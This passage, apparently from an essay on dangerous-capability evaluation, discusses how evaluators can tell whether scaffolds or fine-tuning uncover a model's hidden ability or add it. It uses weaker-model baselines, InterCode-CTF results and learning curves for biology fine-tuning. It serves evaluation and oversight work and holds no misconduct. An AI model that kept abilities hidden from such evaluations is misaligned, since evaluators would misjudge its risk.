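The third test is to run both pipelines on a weaker model, preferably one that almost certainly lacks the ability. If the weaker model scores as well as the stronger one with the new pipeline, the score probably comes mostly from the pipeline. This test would quickly have identified the scaffolds in which ordinary code, rather than GPT-5.4-mini, answered most of the questions.

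The final scores matter as well as the gains. A strong model that rises from 70% to 90% gains less than a weak one that rises from 20% to 60%, but it had only 30 points left to gain. The weaker model may also have hidden ability. In the InterCode-CTF experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved 71 exercises with the new pipeline, not far behind GPT-4o's 81. That could mean the pipeline or the o1-preview planner supplied much of the ability, or that GPT-4o-mini could already solve easy exercises. Without its score on the old pipeline, we can't tell how much it gained.

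Fine-tuning is harder to classify than prompting, because the added information ends up inside the model. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a model with a hidden ability and a model with no ability can start from the same score and both improve with training. It proposes measuring how many bits of information about the task the training stores in the model. The proposal rests mainly on theory and toy examples so far.

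An evaluator can plot the score against the number of training examples. One transcript can't contain much graduate-level biology, so if a single example greatly improves the score on new biology questions, the model probably already had the capability. If the gain takes thousands of examples, it looks more like the training taught the model the biology. The number of examples also gives the agency a rough idea of the effort an attacker would need, since a criminal group with access to the model's weights could write one example far more easily than ten thousand.
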